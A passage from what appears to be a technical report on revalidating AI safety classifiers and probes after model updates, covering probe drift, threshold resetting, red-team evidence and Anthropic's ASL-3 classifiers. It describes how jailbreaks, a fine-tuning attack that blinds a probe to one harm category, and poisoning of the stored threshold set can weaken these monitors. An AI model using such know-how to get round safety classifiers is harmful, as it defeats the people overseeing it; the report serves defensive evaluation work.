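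- **Tokens.** Duan's probes used the activations of the prompt's final token, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. The final token's activations have to prepare the model's answer, so fine-tuning may change them more. When Shire and Kim used the last position instead, AUROC for one update fell by 0.048, although that test also changed the layer.
- **Training data.** Duan had at most 1,000 examples per task, of which each probe saw about 600. Shire and Kim fitted each probe to 3,200. A probe with few examples can pick up accidental patterns that a new backbone no longer produces.
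- **Penalty on large weights.** Shire and Kim chose a strong penalty by testing several. With a weaker one, the worst loss of AUROC at any layer rose from 0.106 to 0.157.
- **Layer.** Duan's figures cover six fixed layers, including some that may suit the task poorly. Shire and Kim's 18 tests use only the layer that worked best on the old backbone.
- **Task.** Shire and Kim studied only harmful prompts, and Duan's largest losses were for personal data.

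Shire and Kim say they cannot separate these causes using their records, so the difference remains unexplained. A developer whose probe resembles Duan's, which was trained on few examples and reads only the final token, should expect it to rank inputs less accurately after the model is replaced. The threshold is the greater concern for a probe like Shire and Kim's.

Neither developer can rely on AUROC alone. Shire and Kim applied Duan's AUROC limits to 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. The limits caught only about 2% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. Measuring only the false-positive rate isn't enough either, because a probe that ranks prompts at random can still flag exactly 1% of the harmless ones. Each developer needs stored harmless prompts to measure the false-positive rate and stored harmful prompts to measure recall.

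Similar activations don't guarantee that a classifier will work as well on the new model. On a standard similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the activations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the classifier's false-positive rate more than tripled when one model replaced the other.

### Estimating the new false-positive rate

Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only stored harmless prompts and the mean and standard deviation of their scores. Suppose a developer has 1,000 such prompts. On the old backbone their scores had a mean of −4.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, and a threshold of 1.0 flagged ten of them. On the new backbone the mean is −3.2 and the standard deviation 2.4. (All these numbers are invented.)

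- Old backbone: the threshold is (1.0 + 4.0)/2.0 = 2.50 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution has 0.62% of its values beyond that point.
- New backbone: the threshold is (1.0 + 3.2)/2.4 = 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, with 4.01% of values beyond it.

The ratio is 4.01/0.62 ≈ 6.5, so the false-positive rate has probably risen from 1% to about 6.5%. The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The normal distribution is only an approximation, and it gives 0.62% for the old backbone when the true rate is 1%. Taking a ratio helps because similar errors in the two estimates partly cancel.

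A related calculation keeps the actual shape of the old score distribution but rescales it to the new mean and standard deviation. Each old score x becomes −3.2 + (x + 4.0) × 2.4/2.0. An old score of −0.5 maps to the threshold of 1.0, so the estimated false-positive rate is the share of old scores at or above −0.5. Shire and Kim tested this calculation on 63 combinations of update and layer, and its estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of them. Among the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly changed, its estimates were that close in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that ignored the change in spread. Both calculations need the mean and standard deviation of scores on the new backbone, so they can explain a change after the developer has scored the prompts there but can't forecast it.

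The developer can also use those new scores to count how many prompts cross the threshold. The table compares the methods on the 156 combinations. "Damaged" means that the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AUROC | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 92% | 90% |
| Direct count | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

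Counting works as well as estimating and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Estimating helps most when few stored prompts lie near the threshold. For example, with 1,000 prompts and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the developer would be counting about one prompt.

Testing on harmless prompts cannot detect a loss of recall in one category of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the backbone's fine-tuning and wants the probe to miss one category. For one of three categories, they succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC limits or the estimated-rate check. Testing on a stored set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected all three successful attacks. But they designed this check after seeing the attack, and nobody has yet tried to evade it.

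### Resetting the threshold

The repair that takes the least work is to score the stored harmless prompts on the new backbone and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels and only one run of 1,000 prompts. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold does not always restore the old recall. After the first Mistral update, recall was 79.1% at the old threshold, but only because the probe was flagging far more inputs of every kind. At the new threshold, recall was 35.1%, below the 39.6% the probe had achieved on the old backbone. In most of the other tests, recall stayed close to its old value or rose.

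The repair is also very sensitive to harmful prompts among the stored ones. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, at most ten may score at or above the threshold. If the set includes ten high-scoring harmful prompts, they can account for all ten, which puts the threshold above every harmless prompt's score. When Shire and Kim added ten such prompts, the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts in each of the nine tests. Adding five reduced recall by at least 10 percentage points in four of the tests.

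An attacker with write access could do this on purpose, and careless labelling could have a similar effect. The developer should restrict who can change the set, and should read the highest-scoring prompts before accepting a new threshold. This reading takes minutes because only a few prompts determine the threshold.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored prompts. One method measures what share of traffic scored above the old threshold, then sets the new threshold to flag the same share. This works if harmful prompts are equally common before and after the update. But when they rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, as they might during a wave of attacks, recall fell to between 20% and 32% because the threshold had risen to keep the share of traffic flagged constant.

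Another method recalculates the means m_j and standard deviations v_j in the probe's formula. This worked with a set of prompts that was half harmful, like the one used to fit the probe. With live traffic, which is nearly all harmless, it raised the false-positive rate to between 5 and 24 times its target. The probe's zero point was originally the average of harmful and harmless prompts. Recalculating on live traffic moved it to the average harmless prompt, so ordinary requests now score about where the midpoint between harmful and harmless used to.

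### Realigning the activations

Realignment keeps the old probe and maps the new backbone's activations onto the old backbone's. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both backbones and fits a matrix A so that A times the new activations is as close as possible to the old ones. The old probe then scores the mapped activations. Fitting A requires the old backbone or stored activations from it.

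Duan ran 216 tests. The probe needed repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired it every time. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but recovery was often almost complete. For personal data, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the old backbone.

Realignment is less reliable for the threshold. Shire and Kim tested two methods of finding A, with 27 tests of each. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests of one method and in 13 tests of the other. A developer who realigns the activations must still measure the false-positive rate and will often have to reset the threshold. However, realignment was much harder to sabotage. Adding high-scoring harmful prompts, up to 1% of the set, changed the false-positive rate by a factor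 of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases.

### Refitting the probe

The developer can also fit a new probe to the new backbone's activations. The original prompt labels are usually still valid, because a harmful request stays harmful whichever model receives it. Labels that describe the model's answers may need replacing.

Refitting works well because the new backbone generally still carries the information, but in a different form. In 42 tests by Duan, refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also found that probes fitted after fine-tuning were about as accurate as those fitted before it, even though the fine-tuning was designed to change the activations the probes read.

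A production probe can take more work to refit than a linear one. Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for cyber-attacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The one they selected passes each token's activations through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score, so that a long harmless text doesn't hide a short harmful request. In very long inputs, it missed 3% of attacks, while a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99%.

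They trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the version that did best on validation data. They also used that data to choose the threshold, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A developer who uses this method has to select the seed and threshold again for a new backbone.

The estimated-rate check may be less accurate for a probe that uses the highest of many values, because such a probe probably reacts more strongly to a wider spread in those values, especially in long prompts. Shire and Kim tested the check on linear probes and a small neural network, all of which used average activations. Directly counting the flagged prompts avoids this problem.

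### Retraining always or checking first

Sahoo and colleagues want developers to retrain their classifiers with every model update. Duan proposes predicting which probes are most likely to fail and checking those first. The prediction uses facts available before anyone tests the new backbone, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's old AUROC. When a developer could check only 30% of the probes, this ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods. Its advantage over simple averages was smallest for backbones missing from its training data, which is the situation a company faces when it launches a new model. Duan presents the prediction as a way to set priorities, not as a replacement for measurement.

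The case for retraining the probe after every model update is weaker than the simulation suggests, because none of the simulated drift came from a real update and much of it was far larger than 1 degree. In Shire and Kim's tests, a probe often needed only a new threshold, and some updates barely affected it. A retrained probe still needs testing, because it is a new classifier.

A developer with fifty probes and a single new backbone might as well check all fifty, because one run of the stored prompts produces the activations for every probe at every layer, and computing the scores takes little additional compute. Predicting which probes to check is more useful when checking takes more work, such as when a company hosts hundreds of customers' fine-tuned models that each need their own run, or when the checks include red-teaming by people.

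Developers should therefore measure every probe's false-positive rate and recall after every change of backbone, including quantization. If only the false-positive rate has changed, a new threshold may be enough. If recall at the new threshold is too low, as it might be after the first Mistral update, developers should refit the probe. Realignment is a reasonable stopgap when the labelled prompts are no longer available.

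## Deciding which earlier evidence still holds

A developer who retrains a classifier usually has a lot of evidence about the old one, including labelled prompts, recall figures and red-teaming reports. Some of it may have taken months to collect. To decide what to keep, the developer first separates the test materials from the results.

### Test materials and test results

The labelled prompts, the written policy that defines harmful content, and the recorded attacks don't depend on the classifier, so the developer can reuse them on the new version, as OpenAI did when it re-ran old jailbreaks before releasing Astra. A result, such as a recall of 95% or a month of red-teaming without a successful attack, applies only to the version tested.

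A classifier's test results can go out of date within an hour. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a quick response to new jailbreaks in which a language model writes variations of the reported attack and the classifier trains on them. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. Attacks became much less successful, but the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

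This kind of retraining also uses up test attacks, because an attack that has gone into training, directly or as a variation, no longer shows how the classifier handles attacks it has never seen. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded attacks and trains on 400 of them. If the new classifier catches all 400 and 80% of the other 600, its measured recall is 88%, but 80% is a better estimate of its recall on new attacks.

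Searching the training data for exact copies of test prompts will not find variations of them. It is safer to set some attacks aside before anyone generates variations, and to record which original each variation came from. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date keeps the test prompts themselves out of training, but a red-teamer who found a working trick early probably used it again later, so part of the improvement may come from tricks that appear in both halves. A stricter test would keep all the prompts from one red-teamer, or all those that use one method, on the same side of the split.

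A change of policy can make labels wrong even if nothing has leaked. Suppose the new policy permits 40 of 500 prompts that the old one called harmful. A perfect classifier would allow those 40 and so score only 92% recall against the old labels. The developer has to relabel the affected prompts before using them.

Recorded attacks also can't reveal gaps that only the new version has, because people found those attacks by trial and error against one particular classifier.

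### What survives each kind of change

The table covers the five kinds of change described at the start. "Rescoring" means running the stored prompts on the old and new systems and counting the decisions that differ. "Replay" means testing the new version on the recorded attacks that were kept out of training.

| Evidence | Same weights, new hardware | Retrained, same recipe | Retrained, new hardware or parallelism | Retrained at larger scale | New backbone under a probe |
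|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled prompts and recorded attacks | Valid | Valid after a leak check | Valid after a leak check | Valid after a leak check | Valid after a leak and label check |
| Checks of the training system | Valid | Valid after a check of software versions | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Threshold, recall, false-positive rate and flag rate | Valid after rescoring | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
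| Run-to-run variation | Valid | Valid | Valid after a few new runs | Repeat | Repeat |
| Red-teaming, by the developer or outsiders | Valid after rescoring | Valid after replay | Valid after replay | Repeat | Repeat |

Labelled test prompts remain useful as long as they stay out of the training data. The risk of a leak is greatest when a developer retrains at larger scale, because the added data may come from the same public collections as the test prompts. If the backbone changes, the developer also has to check any labels that describe the old model's answers.

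Checks of the training system cover the programs and machines that produced the classifier. They remain valid when the finished weights are served on other chips, although the developer still has to test saving and reloading on those chips. They also remain valid after retraining with the same recipe if library and driver versions have not changed. The developer has to repeat them after changing the training hardware or parallelism, and training at larger scale usually changes both the number of devices and how the work is divided among them. A new backbone also requires rechecking the program that extracts activations, because it has to read a different model.

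Earlier measurements such as recall can still hold after a change of serving hardware, because the change affects only inputs that score close to the threshold. If none of 3,000 stored prompts is classified differently on the new hardware, the true share that would be is probably below 0.1% (3 divided by the number of prompts, with 95% confidence). That bound is tight enough for recall, but a change of 0.1% could double a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the developer needs to test many more harmless prompts than harmful ones. If the move also involves quantization, the developer should measure everything again.

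Measuring these figures again after any retraining or change of backbone takes so little work that there is no reason to rely on the old ones. Shire and Kim's results show how unreliable the old false-positive rate would be for a new backbone.

Run-to-run variation depends on the training recipe, so an earlier estimate of it still holds when the developer serves old weights on new chips or retrains with the same recipe. New training hardware should leave the variation about the same, and a few runs can confirm this. A larger model, more data or a new backbone changes the recipe, so the earlier estimate may be too high or too low.

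The entries for red-teaming are the hardest to defend. After retraining with the same recipe, the table lets a developer keep the old result if a replay shows that no closed gap has reopened. If the hardware or parallelism is new, the only added condition is that the training system passed its checks. But D'Amour and colleagues showed that models from one recipe can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data, and attackers look for such inputs. The old result is therefore evidence that classifiers built this way are hard to attack, but weaker evidence that the new one is. If a missed attack could contribute to mass casualties, the developer should repeat the red-teaming even after a small change. After an increase in scale or a change of backbone, a replay is not enough for any classifier, because too much of what the red-teamers attacked has changed.

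When an update combines several changes, the strictest entry in each row applies.

### Anthropic's case for its 2025 classifiers

When Anthropic first released a model with its ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, it had to decide how much to rely on earlier evidence. These safeguards are stronger protections for models that might help people with a basic scientific education obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They include classifiers that read prompts and answers in real time. Much of the evidence that such classifiers resist attack came from red-teaming earlier versions.

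In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Graders told participants how complete their answers were. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with a mean of 50. Anthropic regards universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on all or most questions in a field, as the main danger because building a weapon would require answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.

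The mean of 50 hours comes from only the four participants who succeeded. The other 335 might have needed far longer, so the mean probably understates the effort for a typical participant. The feedback also made the task easier than a real attack, and participants needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. But an attacker can copy a method from whoever finds it first, so the fastest participant's time is a better measure of security than the mean.

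Anthropic also argues that jailbroken answers consistently contained less useful detail than those of a model without safeguards. The jailbroken answers scored lower on seven of the eight questions, including the sixth, where they averaged 6.0 points against 9.6. But they scored higher on the second, at 4.8 against 4.4. Participants moved on as soon as they reached a passing score, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the figures don't show how much they could have extracted with more effort.

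In an earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours in total on the task, by Anthropic's estimate. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would.

Neither group attacked the classifiers that Anthropic was about to release. Anthropic warns that the production classifiers were smaller and had a lower false-positive target, so they might be less robust. Both differences make this more likely, because smaller guard models usually do worse and a lower false-positive target requires a higher threshold. The subject also changed, from chemical weapons in the public challenge to biology in most of the later tests. By the standard in the table above, Anthropic had to repeat the red-teaming.

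People repeated some of the work, and automated tests repeated much of it. These tests counted a case as blocked if the release candidate, the version intended for release, stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

| Test material | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
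| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised in known ways to make about 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, which paid outsiders to find weaknesses | 98.3% |

The low figures for WMDP and VCT are not alarming, because both benchmarks leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic did not aim to block everything in them. But it is unclear what figures would have been right, so these two results are most useful as a baseline for the next version.

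The 99.7% average doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak among the attacks tested. About 30 of the 10,000 examples got through, and a disguise that worked on all 25 questions would account for only 25 of them. A developer who runs a test like this should report the worst result for any single disguise as well as the average. The test also used answers from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a new model's answers may be harder for a guard model to classify.

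Only the bug-bounty attacks directly link the old evidence to the new classifiers. The share that got through fell from 6.9% with Anthropic's previous system to 1.7% with the new one. Anthropic says the previous system withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. That description matches the study with invited red-teamers, not the public challenge, in which four people found a universal jailbreak, so the figure of 50 hours has no such link to the release candidate. The bug-bounty attackers had written their prompts against an early version, and nobody had adapted them to the new one. Anthropic does not state whether it kept these attacks and their variations out of training.

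The evidence on new attacks against the release candidate is limited. Anthropic reports that its bug bounty and other red-teaming found several jailbreaks, most of which gave badly degraded answers, and that it had effective remedies for them. It doesn't say how many people took part or how many hours they worked, so readers can't compare this result with the earlier ones.

Anthropic also tested how much help one recently found jailbreak would give. It asked 24 people with a scientific background but no experience in biology to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, within statistical error, despite getting an extra day because of technical problems. With groups this small, the trial could easily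 have missed a moderate difference. Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

The older results support the claim that classifiers of this design can make a universal jailbreak take days of skilled work, when most models at the time had jailbreaks that anyone could find online. They don't support a specific number of hours for the version that Anthropic released. The re-tests make it unlikely that this version was much weaker against known attacks, but its resistance to new ones depended on red-teaming that Anthropic describes only briefly, and on how fast the company could respond. Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

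### Evidence from production in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic was relying less on pre-release tests than on experience in use, mainly the fact that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. Its *Risk Report* (2026) refers to the 2025 tests but notes that the classifiers have "evolved significantly since then". Anthropic had changed them repeatedly to resist attacks better and to cut costs.

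Evidence from production covers the classifiers in their real setting, with real attackers. But the record spans many versions, so the latest one may have been in use for only a small part of the period. Finding no jailbreaks is also informative only if the developer would have noticed them. Anthropic concedes that it can't tell whether its searches of private forums found no jailbreaks because there were none or because its contractors failed to get in. It had also scaled back offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers analyze conversations later, because the results were not actionable enough. In 2025 it had presented this monitoring as a way to discover jailbreaks in use.

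The February report adds two practices for handling changes. Before deploying a significantly changed system, Anthropic "in general" runs a dedicated bug bounty on it, which produces red-teaming evidence specific to the new version. However, Anthropic does not define a significant change, and "in general" allows exceptions. Anthropic also regularly runs the rescoring check from the table by sending identical test prompts to its own servers and to those of Amazon and Google, and verifying that all three block the same content.

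In August, Anthropic disclosed an incident that exposed a gap in both practices. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw flagged conversations. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with a language model, and staff who read the most suspicious ones found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

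No test of the classifier would have revealed this, even a recent one, because the classifier was working. The developer should therefore record in the evidence file which traffic each result covers, and confirm after every change that all of that traffic still passes through the classifier. One way to confirm this is to send a few harmful test prompts through every product and internal platform and check that the system both blocks and logs them.

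The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding new jailbreaks. If so, a period with few or no bug bounty reports is weak evidence that a new version is secure.

The strongest reason for relying on old red-teaming has been that repeating it takes so long, but that may be changing. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports comparing an automated red-teaming system with the best human entries in its bug bounties, across eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. The automated system won in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic has not yet published the details, and the eight questions all concern biological weapons. If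 the result holds more widely, developers could red-team every retrained version before release. It would also mean that earlier human red-teaming understated what a determined attacker could achieve.

### What policies and laws require after a change

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, took effect in July. It is the only one of the rules discussed here that mentions safety classifiers by name. Anthropic commits to keeping its classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its name for the guard models described above.

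This wording makes the first version the standard of comparison, which matters when updates are frequent. Suppose a developer compares each version only with the one before and accepts a loss of up to one percentage point of recall. Recall could then fall from 95% to 85% over ten updates without any version failing the test. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the first version and also compare every new one with it. Comparing robustness means attacking both with the same current methods and the same effort, because an attack rate measured on the first version in 2025 reflects the attacks used at the time.

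Anthropic's policy does not specify which tests to repeat after retraining. The company has to track noteworthy changes to its safeguards and report them, generally in the next Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model or an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A weaker classifier does not trigger this earlier analysis, so the public might learn of it only months later. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page its October 2024 plans to retrain, validate and test classifiers against newly discovered attacks, but describes them as non-binding.

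The 2025 safeguards report was more specific about when to recheck the evidence. Anthropic promised to reassess its whole argument at least once a year, and to investigate and act within 30 days of learning of a change that could materially weaken it. It would monitor persistent changes to the safeguards, among other things. It would also reconsider the argument before releasing a novel model, offering an existing model in a new product, or allowing a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Other developers could adopt this list and add retraining the classifier itself.

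Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the provider of a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". In 2024, the Act defined this as a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A classifier that screens a general chatbot is unlikely to be a high-risk system by itself, but a classifier could fall under these rules as part of one, such as software that ranks job applicants.

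The Act's duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, so a provider that relies on a classifier for this can't ignore a change that weakens it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models asks signatories to update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Retraining a classifier would not always meet that condition, but a large loss of recall on weapons questions probably would.

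The most useful procedure to borrow for revalidating safety classifiers comes from medical-device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-based device submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker needs no new submission for changes that stay within it.

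A classifier's developer could write a similar plan before retraining. A hypothetical plan might allow new training data from named sources and up to twice as many training examples, require at least 90% recall in every harm category, and require full red-teaming if the model's size or backbone changes. Writing these limits down in advance makes it harder to decide, after a disappointing result, that the old evidence was good enough.

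## Setting the threshold and comparing the old and new classifiers

A retrained classifier needs its own threshold before anyone can fairly compare its recall with the old version's. At the old threshold, the new version may catch more harmful prompts only because it flags more prompts of every kind, as Shire and Kim's probe did after the first Mistral update.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Regime-Conditional Verification* when they fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to catch disinformation it had been missing. Recall rose by an average of 6.3 points over five training runs, but four of the five classifiers exceeded the study's limit on false positives.

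### Choosing the threshold on harmless prompts

The developer sets the threshold the same way as after a change of backbone, by picking the score that the target share of stored harmless prompts reaches. With 10,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 100th highest score. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, considers it an advantage that this method needs no harmful prompts, because attacks change quickly and are hard to collect, while harmless traffic is plentiful and changes slowly.

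Because of sampling error, a false-positive rate measured on n prompts will usually fall within 2√(p(1 − p)/n) of the true rate p. If the measured rate is 1% on 1,000 prompts, the error is about 0.6 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. Berlin turns the formula into a rule for choosing the number of prompts, n ≈ 4/(r²p), where p is the target rate and r is the acceptable error as a fraction of that target. The table applies the rule to four targets.

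| Target false-positive rate | Prompts for an error of ±50% | ±25% | ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.05% | 32,000 | 128,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

The precision depends on the number of flagged prompts. In every row, an error of 50% requires 16 flags, 25% requires 64 and 10% requires 400. At a target of 0.05%, even 200,000 harmless prompts produce only about 100 flags, and the true rate could be from 0.04% to 0.06%.

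The measured false-positive rate always equals the target on the prompts used to set the threshold, so the threshold has to be checked on a separate set. Berlin set thresholds for a credit-card fraud detector on 59,706 legitimate transactions and tested them on 139,315 others. At a target of 0.1%, the measured rate was 0.1005%. At a target of 0.01%, it was 0.0093%, but only 13 transactions were flagged, so Berlin's confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.005% to 0.016%.

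A large set doesn't help if it differs from what users send. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails that compare texts for similarity, set a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless replies for either of two language models. On new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Sampling error can't explain the increase, because a threshold that flags none of 192 harmless replies will rarely have a true false-positive rate above 1.6% on similar replies. The set should therefore include examples from each product, language and format the classifier will screen, in realistic proportions.

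Rounded scores can also make a target false positive rate impossible to reach. Between 0.5 and 1, the bfloat16 format can represent only values about 0.004 apart, so it stores every score above 0.998 as exactly 1. If 0.3% of harmless prompts score that high, no threshold can flag just 0.1% of them. The developer can avoid this by computing the score in FP32 or by setting the threshold on the difference between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe".

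When comparing two versions, the developer should set both thresholds on the same harmless prompts. If the set contains more suspicious-looking prompts than usual, both thresholds will be too high, and much of the error will cancel in the comparison. The developer must also compare the versions at the false-positive rate the classifier will run at, since a version that does better at 1% may do worse at 0.05%.

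### When users have set their own thresholds

Some companies offer their classifier as a service that returns scores, and each user sets the threshold for flagging content. After the provider retrains it, the classifier may flag quite different content at the same threshold.

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide says that the company plans to continuously upgrade the model behind its moderation service, and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. The technical reference, OpenAI's *Moderations*, lists both a dated model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and omni-moderation-latest. A user with a custom threshold should request the dated model and test any newer one before switching to it.

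The number of items flagged at a fixed threshold can change substantially when a classifier changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, studied Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. In February 2023 they rescored about 99,000 prompts that researchers had first scored before September 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper reports a 49% fall, but its counts give 46%.) About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so just over 10% of the prompts changed label.

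These changes show that results from different dates are not comparable, but not which version was right. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had used Perspective to measure how often 37 models wrote toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts and found that 24 models changed rank, including one that moved from 35th place to 23rd. They found no announcement that explained the changes, and Jigsaw had said that it could not notify users of every update.

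*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API and found that researchers often chose thresholds arbitrarily and did not report them. It also notes that Jigsaw scaled the scores to a dataset that was half toxic. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate for that dataset, a comment scoring 0.90 would be toxic only about 8% of the time on a site where 1% of comments are toxic. Someone who chose a threshold of 0.90 because they took that score to mean a 90% chance of toxicity would therefore get far more false alarms than they expected.

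Perspective's users will soon need new thresholds anyway, because the service is closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it whenever adding new results to a comparison. If the control scores have changed, the older results need rescoring. Someone who uses a classifier to block content can likewise rescore a stored set of harmless texts and choose a new threshold if the false-positive rate has changed.

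Berlin proposes that providers convert each version's raw scores to a fixed scale, where a threshold of 0.30 always means a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.50 means 0.1% and 0.70 means 0.01%. The provider recalculates the conversion for every release, so users can keep their thresholds. The raw scores in Berlin's fraud test show why this helps. The threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate was 0.0207, while the threshold for 0.01% was 0.9993. But the evaluation covers one fraud detector, not a series of retrained versions, and the stated rates apply only to users whose harmless traffic resembles the provider's. The fixed scale also doesn't guarantee any level of recall, so the developer has to compare recall separately.

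### A paired comparison

In the following invented example, a developer has set both versions to the same false-positive rate and run them on the same 2,000 harmful prompts.

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 1,864 | 36 | 1,900 |
| Old version misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 1,904 | 96 | 2,000 |

Recall rises from 95.0% to 95.2%. The new version misses 36 prompts that the old one caught and catches 40 that the old one missed, so churn is 76/2,000, or 3.8%.

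McNemar's test uses only the 76 prompts on which the versions disagree, because the others say nothing about which version is better. If the two had equal recall, each disagreement would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

(40 − 36)² / (40 + 36) = 0.21,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.65. A split at least this uneven would occur in roughly two out of three tests of equally good classifiers, so there is no evidence that the new version is better or worse. The test compares these two classifiers only. Whether the new training system tends to produce different classifiers is a matter for the permutation test across runs described earlier.

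Release depends on how much worse the new version could be. The developer fixes a non-inferiority margin before the test, here one percentage point, and calculates a lower bound for the change in recall. With g gains and l losses among n prompts, the standard error of the change is

√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n.

This gives a standard error of 0.44 points. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the measured change minus 1.645 standard errors, or 0.2 − 0.72 ≈ −0.5 points. Since −0.5 is above −1, the new version passes.

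Keeping the pairs makes the test more precise. If the developer had kept only the two recall figures and treated them as results from separate samples, the standard error would have been 0.68 points and the lower bound −0.9. The developer would then need about 4,900 prompts for each version to match the precision of the paired test.

The margin should reflect what a loss would mean in practice. The old version misses 5% of harmful prompts, so a loss of one percentage point would increase misses by a fifth. A service that receives 10,000 harmful prompts a month would let through another 100 each month.

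If two versions have equal recall and a churn of 3.8%, the new one will meet the one-point margin in only about 74% of tests on 2,000 prompts. Raising this to 80% takes about 2,350 prompts, and a margin of half a point would take four times as many. Developers should calculate how many prompts they need before testing, because they may be tempted to loosen the margin if a good classifier fails by chance.

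A developer with a lot of unlabelled data can save labelling work by running both versions on all of it and labelling only the examples on which they disagree. *Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 Google paper by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, calculates how many of these the new version must get right to show an improvement at the usual 5% significance level: 9 out of 10, 59 out of 100 or 527 out of 1,000. In the example above, it would have needed 46 of the 76. On live traffic, though, nearly all disagreements will be on harmless prompts, so this method is better at detecting a change in false positives than a change in recall. It also never finds attacks that both versions miss.

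### A category that fails while the total passes

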